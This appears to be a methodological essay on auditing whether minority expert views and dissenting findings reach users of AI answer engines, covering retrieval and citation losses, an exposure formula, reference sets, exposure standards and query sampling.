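# Measuring whether minority expert views and dissenting evidence reach the users of AI assistants

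## How a view can be available and still not reach the reader

An answer engine is a search product that answers questions in writing and cites sources, instead of only listing links. An AI assistant is a conversational system, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that answers questions with or without searching the web. Many people now come across published evidence through these tools. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, reports that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information.

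A minority expert view is a position that a documented minority of qualified specialists hold and that published evidence supports. A dissenting finding is a published result that conflicts with the conclusion most sources give. Either may sit on a public web page for years without any user of an assistant learning of it. A view or source is available if the system could find it, even if no user ever sees it. Effective exposure is the share of times a relevant answer is viewed in which the reader reads a statement of the view. An exposure audit measures how far effective exposure falls short of what availability would allow.

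### From the question to the answer

Answer engines rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents for a question and a language model uses them to write an answer. The model can then draw on recent or specialised pages as well as what it learned in training.

AI assistants rarely search for the reader's exact words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a help page, describes a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". Saved memories and the user's rough location can also change the search, so two people who type the same question may get different searches. In Google's version, called query fan-out, the model generates several related queries at once. For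 example, a question about a weedy lawn also produces a search for herbicides.

Each search returns candidate pages. The system selects some of them as references, the model writes its text, and the interface displays the text, links and panels. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, followed most of this path by recording the data stream that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser during an answer. They submitted 80 questions 20 times each to the GPT-5.5 Instant setting. On average, it ran 1.45 searches per answer, retrieved about 23 main pages and cited 6.5. The slower GPT-5.4 Thinking setting, tested on a different set of 30 questions, ran 11.8 searches, retrieved 73.5 pages and cited 7.8. The comparison is therefore rough, but a much wider search seems to have added only about one citation. The citation counts may also overstate what readers see, because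 they include supporting pages attached to a cited reference, which the screen may not list separately.

### One study on its way to a reader

Suppose most web pages about an herbal supplement report that it helps older people sleep, but one large trial in a specialist journal finds no effect. Someone asks an assistant whether the supplement works.

The trial may be *not indexed*, meaning it is missing from the collection of pages the system can search. Google says a page can appear in its AI answers only if it is in the index, is eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, and belongs to a site that has not opted out of the AI features. The opt-out is new. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes a test of a switch that removes a site from AI answers without affecting its rank in ordinary search. A journal could therefore be easy to find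 in Google's ordinary results but absent from its AI answers. OpenAI tells site owners to allow its search crawler if they want to be eligible to appear in ChatGPT's answers.

An indexed trial may still be *not retrieved*. Retrieval depends a good deal on how the assistant rewrites the question. In the GPT-5.5 Instant runs that Jiang and colleagues recorded, ChatGPT never searched for the user's exact question, and for questions in Chinese it searched only in English in about 70% of runs. Those runs would have been unlikely to find a dissenting trial available only in Chinese. Retrieval also depends partly on chance. Across the 20 runs of a question, 44.5% of the page addresses appeared only once, so a single run cannot show whether a system "finds" the trial.

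What a model learned in training can also affect what it searches for. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet service to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model with a web search tool, and logged its queries, the ranked list of pages returned and the pages it cited. If the model recommended a brand when answering a question without search, it included that brand in its search queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% for other brands. Something similar may happen with scientific claims, though they studied only commercial questions. A model that learned "helps with sleep" in training could search for benefits and dosage, and the null trial would match neither query well. Chen and Koudas also found that 97% of the pages the model retrieved were absent from Google's top 50 for the same queries, so an auditor who sees the trial on the first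 page of Google knows little about whether an assistant retrieved it.

Next, the trial may be *retrieved but not cited*. The model in this study consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages that ranked first in its own list and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. Some of this gap comes from position alone. In a separate experiment, Chen and Koudas showed models the same eight sources in different orders. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's model cited it about equally often in every position. For ChatGPT at least, a trial low in the list is therefore less likely to be cited, regardless of its quality.

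A trial that passes this stage may still be *cited but not used*, meaning that the answer links to it but does not report its result. For example, the model may cite the trial only for a figure in its introduction, such as the number of older people who sleep badly. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, a 2026 paper on AI search platforms, treats a page's selection and its influence on the answer as separate things to measure, and notes that a link can be present without supporting the sentence it follows.

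The result may also be *stated but hidden behind a panel*, outside the default display, which is what the reader sees without clicking, expanding or scrolling through a panel. If an interface puts caveats in a section that opens on a click, readers who don't click will miss them. They will also miss a trial's title, "No effect of…", if it appears only in the list behind ChatGPT's Sources button. Google makes a similar distinction in its traffic statistics for website owners. According to its page *What are impressions, position, and clicks?*, an item inside an expanding section typically counts as an impression, meaning the user had a chance to see it, only once the user has scrolled to it or opened the section. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reports that the rule also covers links in AI Overviews, the written summaries that Google places in its search results. Although the rule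 concerns links, the same reasoning applies to sentences, since readers can't see either in a closed panel.

Last, the statement may be *displayed but not read*. For example, a reader may see in the opening line that the supplement helps and stop reading before the fourth paragraph, where the trial appears. The cited link rarely helps, because readers seldom open cited sources.

### Why supply cannot stand in for exposure

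Media researchers encountered this problem long before answer engines existed. *Deconstructing the diversity principle* (Napoli, 1999) divided the diversity that communications policy aims for into source, content and exposure diversity. *Platforms and Exposure Diversity* (Ranaivoson and Domazetovikj, 2023) defines source diversity as concerning producers and outlets, and content diversity as concerning what the material contains, such as the opinions it expresses, its origin and its language. Exposure diversity is the extent to which audiences are exposed to, discover and engage with diverse content.

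An answer about the supplement could cite ten websites that all repeat the same favourable review. Its source diversity would look high even though its content diversity on the disputed point was close to zero. If the answer also linked to the null trial but didn't discuss it in the text, the cited material would contain both conclusions, but readers who didn't open the link would learn only the favourable one.

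Source and content measures describe which views are available to an assistant, but users may see an available view often, rarely or never. Suppose two assistants search the same index, which includes a trial that found no effect. One assistant reports the trial in the first sentence of every answer, and the other never mentions it. Both get the same score on any count of the outlets, pages or viewpoints in the index.

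Regulators have run into this difficulty. *Diminished, Enduring, and Emergent Diversity Policy Concerns in an Evolving Media Environment* (Napoli, 2011) recounts how the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, tried in 2003 to weigh media outlets by their potential audience when assessing their contribution to diversity. The following year, a federal appeals court rebuked it for neglecting the audience each outlet actually reached. Napoli also cites a 2005 UNESCO report on languages online, which conceded that search engines make it easy to count web pages but not to tell how often people read them. He asks how much the existence of diverse content should matter "if little of it is being consumed".

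A reasonable objection is that a television channel may have no viewers because nobody wants to watch it, in which case the supplier is not to blame. In *Diversity by design*, Helberger (2011) contrasts "diversity as sent" with "diversity as received" and accepts that nobody can force users to choose diversely. Her article is about helping them do so, with special attention to what she calls choice intermediaries, such as search engines and programme guides, which influence what people come across.

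The objection is much weaker for an answer engine. The system dropped the trial at some step before the person who asked about the supplement could choose whether to read it, and gave them no list of results in which to notice it. Readers' taste explains at most the last loss, where the statement is on the screen and the reader skips it. Deciding how much exposure the trial deserves requires a separate standard.

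This is also a reason to look beyond supply and exposure. *The Unified Framework of Media Diversity* (Loecherbach, Moeller and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 206 articles on media diversity and called for research on different places in the chain that carries information to the public, instead of the classic division into supply and exposure. For answer engines, these places are fairly easy to name, and each can be given a rate.

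### Effective exposure as a product of rates

Take all the occasions on which people put a relevant question to a system. Effective exposure to a view, E, is then the product of four rates:

E = a × s × d × r

- a is the share of those questions for which the system shows an answer;
- s is the share of the answers shown that state the view;
- d is the share of the answers stating the view that do so in the default display;
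- r is the share of the answers displaying the statement in which the reader reads it.

Invented figures for the sleep supplement show how the losses add up.

| Step | Rate | Occasions left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| System shows an answer | a = 0.90 | 900 |
| Answer states the trial's result | s = 0.40 | 360 |
| Statement is in the default display | d = 0.70 | 252 |
| Reader reads it | r = 0.50 | 126 |

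No single rate here looks disastrous, yet about seven readers in eight never learn of the trial. The 12.6% result is a share of all relevant questions. Among answer views alone, a is 1 by definition, and effective exposure is 126 out of 900, or 14%. An auditor has to state which base a figure uses, because search engines do not write an answer to every query. For example, Google switches off AI Overviews for certain news queries, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

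Each rate has to be conditional on the step before it. In the table, 36% of all questions lead to an answer that states the result, 25.2% to one that displays it and 12.6% to one in which somebody reads it. Multiplying these overall shares together, along with the 90% from the first step, would give about 1%, because it counts the early losses again at every later step. Using a rate from the wrong population can cause the opposite error. For example, readers might take in 80% of the sentences in a typical answer but only half of the statements about this trial, which tend to come near the end. Using 0.80 for r would then overstate the final share as about 20% instead of 12.6%.

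Multiplying simple averages across questions can give the wrong exposure rate. Suppose two questions are asked equally often, and each is always answered with nothing hidden. For the first question, 80% of answers state the view and readers read 10% of those statements, so exposure is 8%. For the second, 20% of answers state it and readers read 90% of those statements, so exposure is 18%. Average exposure is therefore 13%. Averaging the stating rates and the reading rates separately gives 50% for each, and multiplying them gives 25%. The correct reading rate weights each question by how many of its answers state the view. That rate is 26%, and 50% times 26% is 13%.

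The formula leaves out the few readers who open a panel and find the statement there. In the table, 108 answers state the result only outside the default display. If readers opened and read 5% of those, the total would rise from 126 to about 131. If readers open panels more often than that, the auditor should add a separate term for them.

The formula does not include citations. A model can cite a source without stating its view, since it may cite the trial for a background figure or attach the link to a sentence that contradicts it. It can also state a view without citing its source. It may remember the result from its training, and so state it without retrieving or citing anything, or it may take the result from a news article and cite the article instead. In the commercial answers that Chen and Koudas collected, 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands the user had not named had no support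 in any cited page that named the brand, and 31% of its answers contained no citation. When they replayed the questions and logged the searches, practically all of the 22,315 page addresses ChatGPT cited had come from its own search, so a page does need to be retrieved before it can be cited.

A model can probably recall a large internet provider more easily than a single trial, so uncited statements of dissenting findings may be rarer than those brand mentions. Still, *Synthetic Sources?*, a 2026 audit of four generative search engines, also found that a relatively small share of answers had no citations, and took this as a sign that the models occasionally draw on internal knowledge.

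A citation count can therefore include answers that omit a trial's result and exclude answers that report it. Suppose that 40 of 100 answers cite the null trial but only 10 of those report its result, and that another 15 report the result without citing the trial. The citation rate is 40%, while s, the rate that matters to the reader, is 25%.

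## Deciding which views should reach readers, and how often

A finding that 25% of answers state a trial's result is neither good nor bad by itself. To judge it, an auditor needs a reference set, which lists the views and evidence that bear on the question, and a target exposure, which says how often or how fully each view ought to appear. The auditor should write both down before anyone collects answers, because an auditor who has already read the answers may be tempted to drop an awkward view or choose a target that the assistant already meets.

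### Building the reference set

*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work a good reference set can take. A panel of 12 specialists wrote 67 questions about cuprates, copper-based materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. The team gathered the references of 15 review articles and added 28 experimental papers, because the newest review dated from 2020. This produced 3,279 papers, and the team used the 1,726 experimental ones. For one question, about the evidence for a "quantum critical point", the panel listed ten things a complete answer should include. The best answers from six AI systems covered only a few of them. Those systems date from December 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current assistants, but an auditor could use a list like this to check answers for specific items.

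Few auditors can recruit 12 specialists. They can combine four kinds of published source instead, each with its own gaps.

Expert surveys measure the split of opinion directly. The IGM Economic Experts Panel, run by the University of Chicago, asks economists at elite US universities whether they agree with statements about policy. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) uses several of the panel's results. In one, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. The panel was more divided on whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs: 38% agreed, 27% were uncertain and 36% disagreed. These percentages leave out panel members who had no opinion or did not reply. A survey's results also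 depend on whom the organisers invite and how they word the statements, and they don't show what evidence each opinion is based on.

Systematic reviews search for all the studies on a question and assess them by stated rules, so they show the evidence that a survey leaves out. They miss anything published after the search, and their quality grades depend partly on who does the grading. *Qualichem In Vivo*, which tested a tool for rating animal studies of the chemical bisphenol A, reports that scientists who applied the same criteria to a study differed substantially in their assessments.

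Consensus statements from expert committees can hide disagreement. According to *Qualichem In Vivo*, strong personalities can dominate a committee, and members may keep quiet when they disagree with the majority or the chair. A unanimous statement is therefore weak evidence that everyone agreed. A recorded dissent, such as a minority report, is much more useful to an auditor. However, a minority view on the committee may not be a minority view in the field, since the split may only reflect how the organisers chose the members.

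The last option is to code the literature, which means having people read a sample of papers and record which view each one supports. This can turn up views that no survey asked about, but it counts papers rather than people, so a productive laboratory is counted many times. It is reassuring when different methods agree. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that surveys of publishing climate scientists and counts of papers both give a consensus of about 97% on human-caused global warming.

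Coding is only as good as the coders' agreement. Suppose two people independently label the same 100 papers, and each assigns 80 to the majority view and 20 to the minority view. They give the same label to 90 papers, which sounds impressive. But two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, allows for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance:

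kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

Even this figure overstates how well the coders agreed on the papers that matter most here. Both coders chose the minority label for 15 papers, and only one did for another 10, so they agreed on just 60% of the papers that either considered dissenting. An auditor should publish this percentage next to kappa and ask a specialist to settle the disputed papers.

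### Telling a minority view from a fringe claim

A reference set that admitted every claim on the web would be useless, and one that admitted only the majority view would make the audit pointless. An auditor can check four things from public records:

- *Relevant expertise.* Do the people who hold the view publish research on this question? The 1995 "Leipzig Declaration" purported to refute the consensus on climate change. As *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* recounts, many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it.
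- *Published evidence on the disputed point.* Credentials cannot replace this. *A dangerous balancing act* argues that scientists' qualifications are irrelevant when they advocate a position the evidence doesn't support.
- *Independent support.* Have at least two groups reached the view separately? *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* gives the reason: any individual may be biased, but several perspectives may cancel out one another's biases.
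- *A reply to the main criticism.* If specialists have published a serious objection, have the view's supporters answered it with data or argument?

The auditor still has to choose somewhat arbitrary cut-offs, such as 5% of surveyed specialists or two independent groups. On a panel of 50, the 2% who disagreed about the carbon tax would be one economist, who might well be right. The best protection is to set the cut-off early and report whether a stricter or looser one would change the audit's result.

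A view's prominence should not determine whether it enters the reference set. In September 2025 the US president warned against taking paracetamol during pregnancy. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of the episode, criticises coverage that presented those warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid sides. It recommends that journalists separate genuine scientific debate from disagreement between evidence and political claims. Auditors need to make the same distinction, so any specialists who see a risk belong in the reference set if they pass the four checks, regardless of how often politicians repeat their views.

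These checks work badly for some cases, such as a trial published last month, which no survey or review will include and nobody has had time to repeat. The auditor can list it as a dissenting finding, with its date and design, without calling it a minority view, because nobody yet knows how many specialists accept it.

If no view has a majority within a discipline, the reference set should list them all and drop the word "minority". If two professions disagree, it should give a figure for each, because a combined figure depends on how many people from each profession were surveyed. Suppose 90% of pharmacologists but only 60% of sleep physicians think a supplement works. Support would be 75% in a survey of 100 people from each profession, but 82.5% in a survey of 300 pharmacologists and 100 sleep physicians.

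AI systems may also repeat views that specialists used to hold. Guo and colleagues found that AI systems cited early evidence for one theory of how electrons pair up in certain cuprates, without mentioning later work that revised it. A view can still appear in hundreds of papers after most of its supporters have abandoned it. Every entry in a reference set therefore needs a date and, where appropriate, the label "superseded". The auditor should also judge answers by what specialists knew on the day the answers were collected. If an assistant correctly reported in March that 10% of specialists held a view, its answer should still count as correct even if that view is shown to be right in June.

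### Can a language model build the set?

Coding thousands of papers by hand is slow, so auditors will want to automate it. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried this on research into what makes some materials superconduct at high temperatures, a question on which physicists still disagree.

The researchers found 179,538 publications on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, about 17,900 papers. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and specialists refined the groups into nine candidate mechanisms. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini model, given about 25 examples chosen by specialists, then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 ("not relevant") to 5 ("fully supportive"). About 30% of the papers (5,446) received at least one score above zero. These papers supported an average of 1.79 mechanisms each,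 so physicists in this field don't divide neatly into groups that each support a single mechanism.

The results largely match what specialists already believed. For example, they show one long-dominant explanation losing support to several rivals after the discovery of cuprates in the late 1980s. The team tested the stability of the scores on 50 random papers by varying the wording of the instructions and abstracts, the randomness of the output, and the model itself. The overall pattern of scores stayed largely the same, and changing the model made the most difference.

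These tests show that the method is consistent but not that it is accurate, because a model that misread the same kind of paper in the same way every time would also pass them. The main text gives no score for how closely the models matched human coders, and all the models compared came from OpenAI's GPT series.

For an exposure audit, the design has two more serious problems. It keeps only the most-cited tenth of papers and so discards the little-cited ones, where a dissenting finding is most likely to be. The scale also has no score for evidence against a mechanism. On a scale like this, a trial showing that a supplement does nothing would score zero, the same as a paper on an unrelated subject.

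Cheng and colleagues also tried a weighted version, multiplying each paper's score by its number of citations and by a factor favouring newer research techniques. With their settings, a technique introduced 20 years ago counts about 37% as much as a new one, and a paper with 1,000 citations counts 50 times as much as one with 20. The weighting shifted support between mechanisms, for instance towards "charge density wave" explanations of cuprates. So the measured state of opinion depends partly on a decision about whose work should count more, which the auditor can't leave to a model. The team warns that citations don't necessarily reflect scientific truth and that the method doesn't distinguish supportive citations from critical ones.

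At present the method seems best suited to drafting a list of candidate views and finding papers for each. Specialists should then code a random sample that includes little-cited papers and papers the model scored as zero. This check matters more when the auditor uses a model related to the assistant under test, because both models may miss the same view and the audit would then fail to detect the omission.

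### Five standards for target exposure

There is no agreement on how much exposure a view deserves, so an auditor has to choose a standard and defend it. Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023), in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*, found no single best measure of media diversity and no consensus on the baseline.

Suppose 80% of specialists think the sleep supplement helps older people sleep and 20% think it has no effect, and a typical answer covers the point in 200 words. The share of those words that goes to the minority view and the share of answers that mention that view at all need separate targets.

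If coverage is proportional to expert support, a minority view held by 20% of experts gets 20% of the text, or an average of 40 words per 200-word answer. An assistant could reach this average by giving the view 40 words in every answer, or by giving it all 200 words in one answer out of five and omitting it from the other four. The share of text is the same, but in the second case four in five readers never hear of the disagreement.

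A standard *proportional to strength of evidence* can reverse the result. Suppose eight trials with 100 participants each support the majority view, and one trial with 1,200 participants found no effect, as the minority view holds. If the auditor weights trials by participants, the minority view has 60% of the evidence and should get 120 words of a 200-word answer. Counting participants is crude, and a reviewer who found faults in the large trial would give it less weight. Still, expert support and evidence can favor different views, especially soon after a large study appears.

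*Equal space* gives each view 100 words. A *minimum mention* rule ignores proportions and requires, say, one 20-word sentence in at least 95% of answers. *Relevance to the reader's decision* sets the target by question. Someone deciding whether to take the supplement needs to know that it may not work, but someone asking which plant it comes from does not. If 60% of the audit's questions are about whether to take it, the view should appear in all of those answers and can be left out of the rest.

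| Standard | Words for the minority view, out of 200 | Share of answers that should mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert support | 40 | 100% if every answer must comply; as low as 20% if only the average must |
| Strength of evidence | 120 | 100%, or as low as 60% |
| Equal space | 100 | 100%, or as low as 50% |
| Minimum mention | about 20 | at least 95% |
| Relevance to the decision | enough to explain what the reader might do differently | 100% of the relevant questions, here 60% of all questions |

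In the previous section's example, 40% of answers stated the null result. That is below the minimum-mention target of 95% but above 20%, the lowest rate that a proportional standard allows.

News researchers often apply such targets to an average across recommendations. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, say that a single set of recommended articles need not cover the full spectrum of opinion as long as all the recommendations together do. This is reasonable for someone who opens a news app every day, but less so for someone who asks about a supplement once and acts on the reply. For answer engines, the main measure should therefore usually be the share of answers that mention a view, with the share of text as a secondary measure.

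### The false-balance objection

Any standard that gives a small minority a lot of room risks what media critics call false balance. If a report presents two sides as comparable when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one, readers may conclude that experts are still arguing.

Koehler found the effect even when people saw the exact split of expert opinion, which should have made it hard to find. In one experiment, 393 people each saw a statement from the economists' panel, along with the percentages who agreed, were uncertain and disagreed. Some also read a short comment from one economist on each side. They all then rated how far the panel agreed. On the two statements with strong agreement (93% and 86%), people who had read the comments perceived clearly less agreement than people who had seen only the percentages, and were less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government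 policy. On the two statements that divided the panel, the comments made little difference.

In three earlier experiments with film reviews, participants estimated each film's overall score. Reading one very positive and one very negative excerpt made them slightly worse at telling films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which forced them to read it. AI answers are mostly prose and seldom include a table of expert opinion, so their readers may be at least as vulnerable to this effect, although Koehler didn't test AI answers or scientific topics.

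Climate research suggests the same. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes experiments in which contrarian views affected readers regardless of where the views came from. A statement stressing the broad expert consensus led participants to give those views less weight.

These experiments are good evidence against giving equal space to a view with 5% support, but weaker evidence about an 80/20 split. Koehler used that split as an example in a University of Waterloo article, but the closest case in the experiments was 86% in favour, 10% uncertain and 4% against. The results also don't support leaving the minority out. The people who judged expert agreement best had also seen the minority in the table, and the distortion came from adding one comment for each side.

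But leaving out real disagreement misleads readers too. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* argues that outright science denial and the political use of experts to cut debate short make the same mistake of disregarding scientific uncertainty and legitimate disagreement. It supports publishing minority reports from expert committees, much as judges on the US Supreme Court publish dissenting opinions. A reader who hears only that a supplement works will be surprised, and perhaps less trusting, when the news reports a trial that found no effect.

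Weight-of-evidence reporting tries to meet both concerns. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* describes it as giving each position weight according to the evidence behind it, while keeping contrasting positions visible. An answer about the supplement might say that most specialists think it helps, that about one in five disagree, and that the largest trial found no effect. That takes about 25 words, satisfies the minimum-mention rule and shows the reader how large the minority is. Koehler's results suggest that numbers alone may not undo the effect of two opposing quotations, so an auditor should record both whether an answer states the level of support and whether it presents the views as a debate between equals.

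### How theories of democracy become metrics

The choice between proportional and equal space has a longer history in research on news recommenders, the software that picks articles for each reader. Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018), in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, argue that one must decide what diverse exposure is for before defining it. If the aim is individual autonomy, the test is whether users are satisfied and know their options. If it is public deliberation, designers might measure how much people engage with opposing political views. Under an adversarial conception of democracy, which values dissent and challenges to those in power, the test is how visible minority voices are.

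Vrijenhoek and colleagues turned a related set of four models into formulas. A *liberal* recommender follows the user's preferences and has no target for the mix of opinions. A *participatory* one reflects how common each opinion is in society. A *deliberative* one represents opinions equally, and a *critical* one inverts their usual shares to give unheard voices a platform. If opinion is split 80/20, the minority view's target share is 20% under the participatory model, 50% under the deliberative and 80% under the critical.

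Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in *RADio**, put such comparisons on a common scale. RADio measures the distance between a target distribution P and the observed distribution Q, using a quantity known as Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

Here M is the average of P and Q, and H is entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the shares p in a distribution. RADio uses the square root of JS, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

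Suppose an assistant gives the minority view 5% of its text. Its distance from the participatory target is about 0.20, from the deliberative target 0.45 and from the critical target 0.69. The same answers get different scores because the targets differ. The score also doesn't show the direction of the error. An assistant that gave the minority view about 41% of its text would also score 0.20 against the participatory target, so an auditor should always report the shares next to the distance. As *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) points out, RADio scores are not good or bad in themselves. *D-RDW* (2025), which compares several recommenders, deals with this by listing a target value for each measure and ranking the systems against it.

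RADio can also weight each item by 1 divided by its rank, because people are less likely to look at items further down a list. An auditor could weight the paragraphs of an answer the same way. If an answer has five equally long paragraphs and only the last covers the minority view, that view has 20% of the text. After weighting, its share is (1/5) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 9%. The weights are an assumption about reading habits, and data from actual readers would be better.

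To suit questions of evidence, these metrics need to take their comparison distribution from the reference set. RADio usually takes it from the pool of articles the recommender could have chosen. Suppose 95% of the web pages about the supplement are favourable, mostly because they repeat the same review. An assistant that gave the favourable view 95% of its text would match that pool exactly and score a perfect 0, even though one specialist in five disagrees.

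## Choosing questions and collecting answers

After writing down the reference set, the auditor needs answers to compare with it. The auditor must decide which questions to ask, how to word them, and which country and interface to submit them from. Some of these decisions can change most of the sources an answer cites.

### Whether an AI answer appears

The first thing to measure is *a*, the share of questions for which the system shows an answer. If Google shows no AI Overview for a question about the sleep supplement, the reader gets an ordinary list of results, and it doesn't matter what an Overview might have included about the null trial.

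Software can overcount how often Google shows users an AI Overview. For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) submitted 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy to Google in April 2025 and saw an Overview for 84% of them. In another 157 cases, the code of the results page contained an Overview that Google had hidden from the user. A program that searched the code without checking visibility would have reported about 95%. About 16% of the hidden Overviews had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones, and they often included anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content. An auditor who counted them would wrongly record that Google had shown users these claims.

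Chatbots nearly always reply, so the auditor should record whether the reply answers the question and whether the system searched the web. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, found that when ChatGPT had no location for a "near me" question, 63% of its replies only asked for a ZIP code or city. Drecksler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches*, reports an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that only 6.8% of US desktop queries to ChatGPT produced an answer with citations by May 2026. Many of the others were presumably requests to write or edit something, so the rate for health questions may be much higher. Still, an auditor who forces a search by typing "Search the web:" before every question, as Chen and Koudas did in part of their study, learns only what happens when ChatGPT searches.

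### The same searches a year apart

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) tested when Google shows Overviews by running about 12,000 real English-language queries (11,372, according to the supplement) in 2024 and again in 2025. The 2024 searches covered the seven countries where Google then offered Overviews, and the 2025 searches covered 243. The two rounds produced 2.8 million sets of results.

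By late 2025, Overviews appeared in 229 countries. In the United States, the share of queries with an Overview rose from 42% to 67%. Most countries had rates between 55% and 70%, but Iceland had 7.4% and Somalia 8.3%. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had none. Because the queries stayed the same, the increases must come from changes at Google, not in how people search.

The largest change was in Covid queries, of which Overviews answered 1% in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Aral and colleagues link this to an order that President Trump signed on the first day of his second term, ending government efforts to curb misinformation on platforms, and write that exposure jumped "almost overnight". But they finished one round of searches in early November 2024 and began the next in late August 2025, so their data can't show when in that period the change came or whether it was sudden. The increase was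 far steeper than the 42% rise for health queries in general, so Google probably did make a decision specific to Covid, though when and why are unknown.

The query set also contains only 74 Covid queries. Across seven countries that makes 518 searches, and 1% of those is about five Overviews. Chance can't explain a rise from 1% to 66%, but the 66% could easily be ten points off for Covid questions in general, because searching the same 74 queries in more countries doesn't make them more representative. Overviews also showed sources only 50% of the time on Covid, compared with 92% on other topics, so readers of the Covid answers had less to check.

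Aral and colleagues also compared the variety of information in Overviews and in ordinary results. Software turned each sentence or bullet point of an Overview, and each snippet on the first page of ordinary results, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The variety score is the average distance between every pair of items in an Overview or results page. Overviews scored lower in every topic category. This is good evidence that they are more uniform, but weak evidence that they omit dissent. Sentences in a single passage tend to resemble one another more than extracts from ten websites do, even if both contain the same views. An answer that reported both "the supplement helps" and "the supplement does not help" could still score low, because the two statements are close in subject.

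Overviews also linked more often to the 1,000 busiest websites than ordinary results did, and less often to smaller ones. They cited fewer sources with high credibility ratings, although the ratings covered only about a fifth of the domains. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse for popularity, with the top 1,000 sites supplying 36.5% of the sources in Overviews and 37.8% in ordinary results. The two teams used different queries and popularity rankings, so it would be unwise to assume that Overviews favour large or small sites without measuring how concentrated their sources are.

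### Why published rates for Google disagree

Published estimates of how often Google's AI Overviews appear range from under 10% to almost 90%. Some come from Semrush and Ahrefs, companies that track search terms. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, reports Semrush's figures, and Brandon Himpfen's *Google AI Overviews Appear on 21% of Desktop Search Queries* reports Ahrefs's. Pew Research Center observed real searches. Peec AI's *How often Google AI Overviews appear* describes a test with prompts, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives recent industry estimates.

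| Date | Queries | With an Overview | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Real searches | 18% | Pew Research Center |
| April 2025 | 1,508 questions on baby care and pregnancy | 84% | Hu and colleagues |
| Aug.–Sept. 2025 | 11,372 queries, mostly questions, run in the US | 67% | Aral and colleagues |
| November 2025 | Keywords tracked by Semrush | 16% | Stan Ventures |
| November 2025 | 146 million results pages, from Ahrefs | 21% | Brandon Himpfen |
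| December 2025 | 5,000 logged user queries | 51.5% | Grossman and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 500,000 prompts | 87% | Peec AI |
| July 2026 | Similarweb's search data | 43% | Search Engine Roundtable |

Much of the disagreement comes from the mix of queries. In 2025, Aral and colleagues found Overviews for 60% of questions, 37% of statements and 12% of searches for a particular website. About two-thirds of their queries were questions, so the overall rate works out to about 49%. A set with 10% questions, 30% statements and 60% website searches would give 24%, even if Google changed nothing.

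Grossman and colleagues show that searches on the same subject are more likely to produce an overview when phrased as questions than as keywords. They took 1,000 questions, such as "when was the first cell phone call made", and had a model reduce them to keywords. Overviews appeared for 86.2% of the questions and 76.5% of the keyword versions. For shopping searches, they appeared for 92% of questions but only 17% of keywords for the same products.

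How often AI Overviews appear also changes over time. Similarweb's estimate rose from about 15% to 43% in a year, and Southern (2026) reports in *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* that Overviews now appear for most of the brand names in recent tracking. They are less common for news. Grossman and colleagues found them for only 8.1% of trending queries, and for 4.8% of those that had started trending within the past five days. People who search for a newly published trial while it is in the headlines may therefore see mostly ordinary results.

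Questions about disputed evidence are far more like questions about pregnancy than like a list of tracked keywords. An auditor who used a general figure of 16% or 43% for *a* would probably understate exposure badly, so it is better to measure the rate on the audit's own questions.

### Where the questions come from

Logged queries show what people have typed. The usual public source is ORCAS, a collection of 10.4 million distinct queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine, which both Hu and Grossman used. To protect privacy, its publishers left out queries that few people had made, so questions about a single null trial are likely to be missing. The collection also dates from 2020, before people got used to writing full questions for AI systems.

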